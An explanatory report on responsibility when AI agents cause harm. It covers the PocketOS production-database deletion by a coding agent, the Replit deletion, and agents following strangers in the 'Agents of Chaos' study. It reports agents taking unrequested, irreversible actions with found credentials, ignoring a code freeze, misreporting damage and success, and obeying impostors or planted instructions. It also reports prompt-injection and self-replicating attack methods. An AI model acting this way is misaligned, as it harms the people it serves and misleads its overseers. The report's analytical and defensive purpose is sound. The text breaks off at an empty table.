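# Accountability for AI Agent Failures: Cause, Authority and Responsibility When Agents Do Harm in Several Steps

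## What an AI agent is and who stands behind it

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained to produce text) that other software runs in a loop and connects to tools, so that its output has effects outside the conversation. Agents run code, send email, move files and change records on cloud services. To do this, they use credentials, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens that a computer system accepts as proof that a request is authorized. Agents sometimes cause harm with this access. One deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, which held the live data the business ran on. People then have to establish what happened and decide who is responsible. This is harder than with most software faults because several companies and individuals usually shape what an agent does, and often none of them chose the exact steps it took.

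Researchers define the term slightly differently. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it works in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses practical criteria, which include reliably making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and having write access to a computer. Both definitions exclude chatbots that only answer questions.

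### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the mechanism works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents built on language models work in much the same way.

1. Software assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one time: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the record of earlier steps.
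2. The model produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command".
3. The software executes the tool call, using whatever access it has.
4. The software adds the result to the context and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

The model only outputs text. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, turns that text into actions such as changing a file or querying a database. The system receiving a request typically checks whether the credential is valid for it, not why it was made, so the scope of an agent's credentials matters a great deal. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. They note that on a personal computer, OpenClaw can by default access all local files,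 credentials and services. They instead ran their agents on separate virtual machines, where an owner can limit access to as little as reading a calendar.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, gives a harmless example in its developer documentation. A programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file of code. The model first outputs a request to run the tests. The harness runs them, and a report of three failures enters the context. Next the model outputs requests to read the file and its tests, and their contents enter the context. Its third output is an edit to the file and a request to run the tests again. All three now pass, and the model produces a short closing message.

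No programmer wrote that sequence in advance. The people who built the harness wrote the loop, the tools and the rules about which calls may run, but each call depended on what the previous one returned. If the tests had failed because a software package was missing, the next call might well have been to install it. According to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. The stopping point isn't set in advance either. In an ordinary session, according to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, work ends when the model judges the task complete or needs more information.

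A model can take in only so much text at once, so during a long run the harness replaces older messages with a summary when the context nears its limit. Anthropic warns in its documentation that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. If a user typed "leave the billing folder alone" at the start, that instruction may be missing from the text the model receives at the fiftieth step.

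Users could approve every call, as Claude Code's default settings require, but many people turn the approvals off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% by the 750th session. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages). They still watch the agent, but they have moved from approving steps beforehand to stepping in when something looks wrong.

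Human involvement also varies with the task. Among tool calls from the company's business customers, 87% of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. These figures cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and a Claude model did much of the classifying. The drop is still plausible, because a person who must click through dozens of prompts soon stops reading them. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an alternative in which the user reviews the whole plan before work begins. The user then checks the strategy but doesn't see many of the individual steps.

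### The parties and what each controls

Behind the test-fixing agent stand more people than the programmer who typed the request. The table sets out the usual parties.

| Party | What it controls | In the test-fixing example |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training of the language model, and so its general tendencies when a request is ambiguous or a step fails | Anthropic, which trains Claude |
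| Agent maker | The harness: standing instructions, tools, approval prompts, default settings | Anthropic again, which builds Claude Code |
| Deployer | Where the agent runs, which credentials it holds, which calls need approval | The programmer's employer |
| User | The request, and any approvals or interruptions along the way | The programmer |
| Infrastructure provider | The service the agent acts on: what each credential permits, which actions need confirmation, what backups exist | The company that hosts the code |
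| Author of outside content | Text the agent takes in while working, such as a web page, an email or a bug report | Whoever wrote the documentation of a software library the agent consults |
| People harmed | Often nothing | Customers who cannot log in if the fix is faulty |

One company may fill several of these roles, as Anthropic does here, and a person who installs an agent on a laptop is both deployer and user. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a role can also be split, with several deployers in a chain, each adapting what it received from the one before. Other writers divide the roles differently. Shapira and colleagues call the table's deployer the agent's "owner" and anyone else who interacts with the agent a "non-owner". According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's AI Act has separate roles for providers of general-purpose models, providers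 of AI systems and deployers.

People who write outside content have none of those three legal roles, but they belong in the list because they can influence what the agent does next, even without an account with the deployer. This is possible because a language model receives instructions and ordinary data as one stream of text. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting text that the agent treats as an instruction.

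Each party sees only part of what happens. Anthropic says in its study of autonomy that it cannot reliably group requests from a customer's agent into sessions, so it can examine a single tool call but cannot tell what came before it or what a human checked afterwards. A deployer with suitable records can follow the whole run but knows little about how the model came to behave as it did. Published information fills few of these gaps. Staufer and colleagues found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their survey. Nearly all the agents they covered relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a weakness in one model family can affect many agent makers' products at once.

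Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, treats the model, the software around it and the tools as independent parts with different owners. In a single pass of the loop, the model returns a recommendation, which the software accepts or rejects. The tool then grants or refuses the resulting request, and the software accepts or rejects the tool's answer. Burgess concludes that the agent's owner bears ultimate responsibility for it, but this depends on his premise that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. His description of the chain is useful even without that premise, because it shows where a party could have stopped a step.

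### Four questions about one harm

Suppose the test-fixing agent, while cleaning up after its edit, deletes a folder of data that looked old but that a colleague still needed. The question "Whose fault was it?" combines at least four separate questions.

What caused the loss is a question of fact, about what would have happened if things had gone differently. Obvious candidates include the delete command, the credential that covered the folder, and the lack of a backup. Attribution means tracing an outcome to the agents and people whose actions produced it.

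The computer allowed the deletion, so the agent had permission in the technical sense. But a working credential does not show whether the programmer or the employer had given the agent authority to remove other people's data.

People are morally responsible for an outcome if they can fairly be blamed for it or held to have failed in a duty. This depends on what they knew, what they should have known and what they could have done differently. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) formalize this idea in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*. They measure a party's causal contribution by how much the probability of the harm falls when that party's decisions are removed. Separately, they ask whether a reasonably informed actor in that party's position would have foreseen the harm. Under their scheme, a party that contributed to a harm it could not reasonably have foreseen gets no individual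 share of responsibility.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or be punished for it. The law can impose it on someone who did nothing blameworthy, as strict liability rules do. Companies can also agree by contract, before anything goes wrong, that one will bear a loss that would otherwise fall on another.

Who caused the harm, whether the agent acted within its authority, and who is responsible are separate questions. The programmer's request was a cause of the deletion, because the agent would not have run without it, but the request may have been reasonable. The employer might have to compensate a customer for the lost data even if the agent's maker made the worst mistake. And an agent can stay within its authority and still do damage, if the programmer told it to delete the folder and was wrong about what was in it.

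Accountability is broader than any of the four. A party is accountable if it has to explain what happened, accept judgement and bear consequences. It may have to explain before anyone knows whether it was at fault. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to be answerable for each agent, much as managers are for their staff. They observe that dismissal and liability, which deter human employees, do not apply to agents. The Singapore government's framework for agentic AI similarly keeps humans accountable for what agents do, according to the law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. It also advises organisations to agree with outside parties, such as model developers, on who has which duties.

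The literature does not use these words consistently. Shapira and colleagues use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions. Reid and colleagues define attribution as assigning "causal responsibility", while Hu and colleagues' responsibility scores combine cause with foresight. Two authors can therefore seem to disagree about who is responsible when they are answering different questions. Differences between disciplines add to the confusion, as Shapira and colleagues point out. Psychologists study how people assign blame, philosophers study how people should assign it, and lawyers study how courts decide fault and what follows from it.

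### Harm that builds up over several steps

Sequential harm results from a chain of steps, often with several parties contributing, and each step need not be harmful on its own. Hu and colleagues give the case of an agent with several add-on "skills". Each skill passes its own safety review, but the agent combines them in a way that breaks a regulation, so a reviewer who later checks the skills one at a time will find nothing wrong.

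*Acting with AI* (2026) uses an email example to show how an agent differs from a chatbot. When a user asks a chatbot for a draft email, the model writes one and the user decides whether to send it. An agent with access to the mailbox can look up the recipient, attach a file, send the message and act on the reply before the user looks at the screen again.

Because agents work quickly, people have fewer chances to notice a problem. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and by January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes. Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread among linked agents faster than a human can intervene. This affects responsibility as well as prevention, because it is hard to blame a supervisor for not stopping something that was over before they could read the first alert.

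Having many parties makes the cause of a failure harder to trace, because someone may have to reconstruct the chain of events from records held by different companies. It also makes it harder to tell who authorised an action, since an authorised user's instruction may pass through a second agent, or mix with text from a stranger, before it results in an action. Duties can also fall on parties who lack the power to fulfil them. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that software providers have in some settings pushed risk management onto end users, which works badly when those users lack practical control.

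Irreversible steps appear to be rare. Anthropic classed 0.8% of a sample of 998,481 tool calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 calls, though some may have been simulations. Whether a step can be undone often depends on the service that receives it, not the agent. An hour's work can undo a delete command if the infrastructure provider keeps a separate copy of the data, but the same command may ruin a business if it does not. The dispute over payment may be small if someone can restore the data. Otherwise, one of the parties has to bear the loss, and the deleted files may have included part of the evidence about how it happened.

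## How an agent deleted a company's production database

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the software's production database. The agent was part of Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the data. Anthropic was the model developer, Cursor the agent maker, PocketOS the deployer and Railway the infrastructure provider. The deletion harmed PocketOS, the rental companies that depend on it, and people who had come to collect a car.

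Most of what the public knows about the agent's steps comes from one person, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day. He reproduced the command that deleted the data and the agent's explanation of it, but not the full trace, which is the step-by-step record of an agent's inputs, messages, tool calls and results. Railway replied on 28 April with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a blog post by one of its engineers, Mahmoud Abdelwahab. It mainly covers the part of the incident that Railway's own systems handled.

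### From a staging task to a deleted volume

The agent was working on what Crane calls a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers test changes before customers receive them. It encountered a credential mismatch, meaning that a login detail was not the one the system required. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage on Railway's servers. Crane and Railway agree that nobody had asked it to do this.

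To delete a volume, the agent needed a credential that Railway would accept. It searched for one and found an API token in a file unrelated to the task. An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another, and an API token is a credential for using it. Crane had created this token to let PocketOS add and remove web addresses for its services, but it also worked for every other operation in the account, including deleting storage. Crane writes that he did not know this and would never have stored the token if he had.

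The agent then deleted the volume with a single request. The request contained the token, the name of the operation and the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits that did not show whether the data was live or for testing. Railway's API accepted the token and carried out the request immediately. Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds. If someone had deleted the same volume through Railway's website, Railway would have waited 48 hours before erasing anything, and the customer could have cancelled. The API had no such delay and required no confirmation. Abdelwahab explains that programmers' automated scripts had long relied on the API to act at once, and that it handled the agent's request in the same way as theirs.

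The volume held PocketOS's production data. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how a task in staging led the agent to that volume. When Crane questioned the agent afterwards, its reply attributed the mistake to guessing that the deletion would affect only staging and not checking whether the two environments shared the volume. That may be right, but a model's explanation of its own earlier output is weak evidence.

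Deleting the volume seems to have deleted the backups too. Crane says that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data, and he cites Railway's warning in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes all backups. The most recent copy he could recover was three months old.

### The outage and the recovery

Crane writes that he alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

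By then the rental companies had spent a Saturday morning with customers at the counter and no record of who they were. PocketOS restored the three-month-old copy, which let the companies work again, but every reservation and new account since January was missing. Crane spent the day helping them rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendar entries and confirmation emails. The payment company Stripe kept billing some recent customers who no longer had an account in the restored database. He expected that mismatch alone to take weeks to fix.

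Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered, according to the ABC News report *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reproduces a post by Crane dated Monday 27 April. The dates may differ because of time zones. Crane said that Cooper had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out, and Cooper gave ABC a similar figure.

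Those 30 minutes began when the two men made direct contact, roughly two days after the deletion. It is unclear why this took so long. In his first post, Crane quotes Cooper's reply to his alert but also complains that Cooper had not personally responded in public. The two companies' statements do not show when Cooper learned that a customer's data was missing, which matters for judging how well Railway handled the incident.

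Early articles described the loss as permanent, or close to it. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reported that months of essential data were gone. Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has since recovered all its data, and a follow-up in Tom's Hardware describes the recovery as "apparently in full". The lasting harm was therefore the disruption and the hours of emergency work. Thirty hours had passed when Crane wrote his post, and some reports mistakenly give that figure as the length of the outage.

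Railway has since changed its API so that deletions wait 48 hours there too, and it now also delays the deletion of backups. Crane had asked for further changes: a confirmation step that an agent could not complete by itself (such as a text message to a person), tokens limited to particular operations, backups stored apart from the data they protect, and published commitments on recovery. Unlike a confirmation step, a delay still lets an agent start a deletion, and someone has to notice it within two days. PocketOS noticed within minutes, so the delay would have been enough in its case.

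Abdelwahab also recommends a newer connection that Railway offers to AI agents, which uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. He writes that an agent cannot "go rogue" through it. That may be true of the connection itself, but it doesn't stop an agent from using old tokens that customers have left on their machines. The PocketOS agent found a long-lived token in a file and used it to call the API directly.

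### Where Crane and Railway disagree

The two companies agree on most of the chain. Their accounts conflict on the tokens and the backups, and they place the emphasis differently.

| Point | Crane, for PocketOS | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the deletion | Nobody; the agent did it unasked | Nobody; the agent did it unasked |
| Narrower tokens | Did not exist, so every token had full power | Existed; this token had the widest of four levels of access |
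| Guidance when creating a token | No warning about what it could do | The right choice was not obvious |
| Speed of deletion | Immediate, with no confirmation | Immediate through the API, delayed on the website |
| Backups | Deleted with the volume | Only looked unavailable to the customer |
| Main explanation | Cursor's safeguards and Railway's design both failed | The agent bypassed Railway's safeguards through an old part of the API |

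Abdelwahab describes three levels of token. An account token gives access to everything the customer has, a workspace token gives access to one workspace, and a project token gives access to one project and can be restricted to a single environment in that project. A fourth method lets a customer grant specific permissions to an outside application. Crane had written that nobody could limit a token by operation, environment or resource. If Abdelwahab's list is accurate, Crane was wrong about environments and resources. He may still have been right about operations, since the list includes no token that can only manage web addresses.

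A narrower token might not have saved the database. If the web addresses belonged to PocketOS's live service, Crane would have needed a token that worked in production, and that token could probably have deleted production storage too. Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest route through Railway's system gave customers more access than they needed, which supports Crane's complaint that he had no warning. In a less generous statement to ABC, Cooper described a "rogue customer AI" that someone had granted a token with full permissions. But Crane and Abdelwahab both write that the agent found the token, and neither says anyone gave it to the agent.

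The two accounts of the backups conflict partly because each side could see different things. Crane saw no recent backups and no way to undo the deletion. Abdelwahab writes that the API call also deleted the backup entries, so the customer could no longer see them on screen, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters such as a data centre failure. Since the data was recovered, a usable copy must have survived somewhere. But Abdelwahab does not say which kind of copy it was, and he does not mention the warning in Railway's documentation. If only the disaster copy survived, Crane was right that the backups he was relying on had failed, even though his data was safe. He also could not have known about the surviving copy while Railway's own staff could not confirm that it existed.

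Crane's complaints about Cursor have no published reply. He quotes Cursor's documentation, which describes "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands from damaging production systems, and he says that PocketOS had added its own safety rules. He also lists earlier failures. In one, from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent ran more commands anyway; according to Crane, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug. All of this comes from an angry customer in the middle of a crisis, and Cursor might dispute it or give a fuller version. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. Live Science was waiting for a response from Anthropic when it published *'I violated every principle I was given'*, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either company when it reported the recovery.

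Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. He did not include PocketOS, although it had kept the token where the agent could read it and had no recent copy of its data that it could restore on its own. Whether PocketOS was at fault depends partly on what a small company could reasonably have known about its supplier's tokens and backups.

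The day after the deletion, Crane wrote that he had contacted legal counsel. Once the data was back, he wrote about working with Railway to improve its tools, and Cooper told ABC that the two companies were doing so. Neither ABC's report nor Tom's Hardware's follow-up mentions a lawsuit. Crane told ABC that he would keep using AI every day, but that he had believed his company was protected.

### The Replit deletion of July 2025

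Nine months before the PocketOS case, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. Replit also offers a platform for running the software its agent writes. Lemkin was trying out the product and posting about it as he went. Fortune reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

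Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system, but the agent deleted the data anyway. It later wrote that it had panicked when queries returned empty results, and that it had been told not to proceed without human approval. This case is simpler than PocketOS's in one respect, because Lemkin had ruled out all changes, which clearly included deleting a database.

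The agent also gave Lemkin wrong information about the damage, writing that Replit's rollback function, which returns a system to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself. He told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's answer. Crane also believed for a time that recoverable data was gone, but his information came from Railway's website and documentation. In both cases, the first information about the extent of the loss was wrong and came from a product involved in causing it.

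Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act. Replit supplied both the agent and the platform, so Masad had no other supplier to blame. In the PocketOS case, Cursor supplied the agent and Railway supplied the platform, and only Railway gave a public explanation.

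### Deletion reports from later in 2026

Similar stories kept appearing after April. In July, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a developer's production environment for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data, so this loss may have been more lasting than PocketOS's. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered an allegation that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

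The most widely reported case of the autumn may not belong in this group. On 14 October the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition that the channel TV4 had planned to premiere on 22 November. The newspaper's unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edit. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), a summary of the report published the same day by the Swedish news site Omni, put the loss at many hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" and moved the premiere to the following year, but its press officer knew nothing about an AI agent.

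TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, soon went further and said the cause was the "human factor" and "not AI", according to Landymore (2026), *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. She saw the main problem as a failed backup. The raw footage survived, so editors could re-edit the season from the beginning. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* attributed the finding of human error to an investigation by TV4, though its headline still blamed an agent. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the claim as disputed. On 19 October, Priestley (2026) reported TV4's denial in the trade magazine TVBEurope under a headline that accepted it, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

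Lindqvist also said that it was not an AI agent "that acted independently", but Landymore points out that this does not rule out AI. For example, a person could have told an AI tool to delete the wrong folder, and TV4 could fairly call that human error. The server belonged to Mastiff's side of the production, so its logs would be the natural place to check whether AI was involved. Landymore quotes TV4 and the show's presenter but nobody from Mastiff.

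On the public evidence, someone or something deleted the edit and the backup failed. The claim that an agent did it rests on anonymous sources. The broadcaster denies it, but has its own reasons to prefer a simple explanation. The evidence of an agent's role is much stronger in the PocketOS case, because the customer and the infrastructure provider independently described the same request from the same agent.

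### What incident counts can show

The AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press coverage, lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469. Its entry draws on three reports, gives the correct date and mentions that Railway helped recover the data. One of the three, archived there as *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), came from a cybersecurity news site before the recovery. It dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", although the 25th was a Saturday, and repeats Crane's claims about tokens and backups as established facts. Someone who read only that report would learn that PocketOS faced weeks of reconstruction, but not that the data was recovered.

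The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to write its summaries. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" but doesn't mention the recovery. The monitor also files the case under real estate, presumably because the articles described PocketOS as a rental platform. Human journalists make similar mistakes. Leib's article for ABC describes Cursor as Railway's own code editor, which would make two of the parties whose responsibility is in dispute a single company.

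Investigators can still use these collections to see that a type of failure has happened more than once, find the original statements, and notice what cases have in common, such as the confusion between test and production systems in the accounts of PocketOS, Replit and the July incident. The collections cannot show how often agents delete things they should not. An incident usually enters such a database because someone published it, and what people publish depends on the size of the loss and how much they want attention. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week. A developer who loses a folder and restores it from a backup ten minutes later has little reason to tell anyone, and a large company may have good reasons to keep quiet. Databases can also overcount. One that included the first reports about the Swedish television edit would have counted an agent failure that may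 never have occurred.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products for securing data and AI, including one called Agent Guardian, so it benefits if customers find the number alarming. The figure may well be too low, since many small losses go unreported. It also doesn't show how often agents cause damage, because that depends on the total number of agent sessions. Anthropic's sample of tool calls comes closer to giving a rate, but it counted irreversible actions, which aren't necessarily harmful.

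## How instructions from the wrong source reach an agent and spread

In the PocketOS and Replit cases, the agents deleted data while working on tasks for their own users, and no attacker was involved. Other harms begin with text from someone who has no right to instruct the agent, such as a stranger in a chat channel or the writer of a web page. The agent may then pass that text to other agents, including ones that belong to other people.

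### How data can work as an instruction

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The harness can label the parts of that stream, and developers train models to give a user's request more weight than text from a web page. But the labels are also text, and the model has no separate mechanism that enforces them as a server enforces a password check. If a web page contains an instruction, the model may output a tool call that carries it out.

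Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types the text into the agent's input, and indirect when the attacker leaves it in material the agent will read later. Indirect injection complicates accountability more, because the attacker never has to contact anyone involved. For example, an attacker could plant an instruction in the documentation that the test-fixing agent consults, and the programmer might never open that page.

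Shapira and colleagues consider prompt injection a structural feature of agents built on language models, and doubt that anyone can fix it like a bug. In December 2025, OpenAI compared it to scams on the web and wrote that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Training does make models less vulnerable to it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find such attacks, and reports that earlier OpenAI models were highly vulnerable to the attacks it found. OpenAI then used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6 Sol, which had one-sixth as many failures on one prompt-injection benchmark as the company's best model from four months earlier (The Hacker News, 2026).

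Legitimate businesses can also plant text for agents to read. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that the cloud provider had used prompts to try to get local data and operating instructions from AI agents. Alibaba Cloud was doing this as part of its anti-abuse measures and says it will stop.

### How an agent passes the text on

Planted text can spread when one agent's output becomes another agent's input. In the simplest case, an agent answers an email or writes to another agent and includes the planted text or a paraphrase of it. The text can also spread more slowly through shared files, where it remains in a document or code folder until another agent opens it, perhaps days later and for a different user.

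A model keeps nothing from one session to the next, so many agents keep a memory by writing notes to files that the harness loads when they start again. If planted text gets into those notes, it returns in later sessions and looks like something the agent recorded for itself. OpenClaw agents can also edit the files that hold their standing instructions, and text in those files enters the context on every turn.

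In June 2026, while training GPT-5.6, OpenAI found examples of prompt injections that copy themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company disclosed them on 25 September and likened them to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In the simplest example, described in CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) ("An AI version of the worm attack appears"), a user asked an assistant to answer an email containing planted text, and the assistant copied that text into its reply, where the recipient's agent could read it. Other examples involved files and the workplace chat service Slack. The affected models were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. All the examples occurred in simulated environments, and OpenAI knew of no real attack of this kind.

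Håkon Måløy's blog post *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026) presents a proof of concept for instructions that spread through Word. He published it after 144 days of coordination with Microsoft. Agents can also leave text for one another without an attacker. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026) ("The internet's oldest fear, revived by AI") relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a stranger's public wiki and used it as a message board.

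### Two weeks with six agents

The most detailed public account of agents following the wrong people is *Agents of Chaos*, which Shapira and colleagues published in February 2026. They set up six OpenClaw agents. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. The agents had email accounts, storage, access to the chat service Discord and unrestricted command-line access on their own virtual machines. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them fail.

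The researchers wanted to show that certain failures can happen, which takes only one example. They did not try to measure how often the failures happen or record every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a rate from the paper. The setup was also early and had scheduling faults, and people prompted most of what the agents did.

Natalie, a researcher who did not own the agent Ash, emailed it a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting messages. When she kept pressing, it listed other options, including a reset of the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She approved the reset, then approved it again when Ash asked for confirmation. Ash wiped its local email setup without consulting its owner, Chris, who had to reinstall it.

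The reset did not remove the secret. Ash reported that the password was gone, but Chris could still see the message in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The paper later describes Ash as having deleted the owner's "entire mail server", a stronger claim than its own account supports. The harm was a broken connection, some hours of work, and a false report that Chris might have relied on if he had not checked.

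Another researcher, Aditya, told Ash he was short of time and asked for a table of all emails since the previous day. Ash gave him 124 email records, including senders and subject lines. Most of the records had nothing to do with him. When he asked for the contents, it sent the text of nine emails unrelated to him. Jarvis made a similar mistake with fictitious personal data. It refused a direct request for the Social Security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the full email, it sent the text with the number included.

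In both cases, the agent complied because a stranger asked, and the stranger needed no hidden text or technical skill. The agents Doug and Mira likewise ran commands and moved files for non-owners when the request did not look harmful.

**The false owner.** A researcher took the Discord display name "Chris", the name of Ash's owner, and gave Ash orders. In the channel where they had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account still had the researcher's permanent user ID, and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name. Ash followed the researcher's instructions to delete the files that held its memory and settings, change its own name and reassign administrator access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's standing instructions, which would help on Discord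 but not on services that have no such ID.

A researcher, Negev, persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution", a set of rules for the Discord server. Negev could keep editing the document on a public website, and Ash saved the link in its memory. Negev later added "holidays" with rules for how agents should behave on those days. When he reminded Ash to check the date, Ash followed the new rules, which included trying to get other agents to shut down. It sent Flux a manipulative email to try to shut it down. Negev also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed several people from the server, including researchers in the study.

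Ash then gave Jarvis the link and explained what the constitution was for, although nobody had told Ash to share the document. This is the study's clearest case of a harmful instruction source passing from agent to agent. It shows only part of a chain, because the paper does not report that Jarvis obeyed the constitution or that Flux shut down. Any agent that relied on the link would have received Negev's later edits without further contact from him.

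In a follow-up test after the two weeks, Natalie posed as Chris and told Ash that a person with an invented name was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its full contact list, and within minutes several human participants were asking Natalie about it.

The remaining failures had different causes. Ash had published six researchers' names without asking them, and one of them used this to demand bigger and bigger concessions until Ash agreed to leave the server. A single message from Chris reversed this decision. A non-owner asked Ash and Flux to keep replying to each other, and they continued for at least nine days. About ten emails with large attachments put an email server out of action. Quinn's answers on politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, broke off with an "unknown error", which the researchers attribute to Moonshot AI's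 service. An owner who saw only that message could not have known whose decision had stopped the task.

### Refusals and warnings between agents

The same study records attacks that failed. One researcher asked an agent to post an announcement on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The announcement contained hidden instructions for any agent that read it, so the attack could have spread from one agent to another. The agent decoded the text, identified it as an attack and did not post it. It also rejected instructions inside an image, false claims that its safety settings were off, and more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands.

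Another agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after Natalie told it that this was a harmless exercise. Jarvis, which had leaked the Social Security number, refused to alter a stored email when Aditya told it that a bank account number was wrong. Jarvis could access the files, and Aditya argued that its designers must have intended it to use them, but Jarvis kept to the ordinary email interface.

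Doug and Mira both received an email from a researcher who posed as their owner, Andy. He wrote that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts and that the agents should stop listening to that person. Both correctly refused, but they confirmed their decision by asking Andy's Discord account, one of the accounts that had supposedly been stolen. An impostor in control of that account would have given the same answer. The two agents then treated their agreement as extra evidence, although both had relied on the same check.

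Agents can also pass on warnings and skills through the same channels that carry harmful instructions, so a deployer who closed those channels would lose the warnings and skills as well. In one case, Natalie separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Andy later reminded both to deal with their email, and they posted summaries of their work in a shared channel. Doug then warned Mira that Natalie was using the same approach on both of them. Mira replied that it would stop accepting such requests from Natalie and asked Andy for guidance. In another case, Doug taught Mira how to download research papers, and the two worked out why the method failed on Mira's machine.

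The study cannot show that Claude was safer than Kimi. Ash, which ran on Kimi, had the worst failures, but it also received many of the attacks, and the researchers did not try each attack on every agent. Mira complied with requests that Doug refused, although both ran on the same model.

### Measured rates of spread

Two later studies counted successful and failed attempts. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. One agent coordinated the others, whose roles included retrieving documents, running code and checking compliance. They tested 14 routes by which planted text could reach the team, with 50 different texts for each. An attempt succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted role.

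| Route | Success with instructions to resist | Success with four added defences |
|---|---|---|
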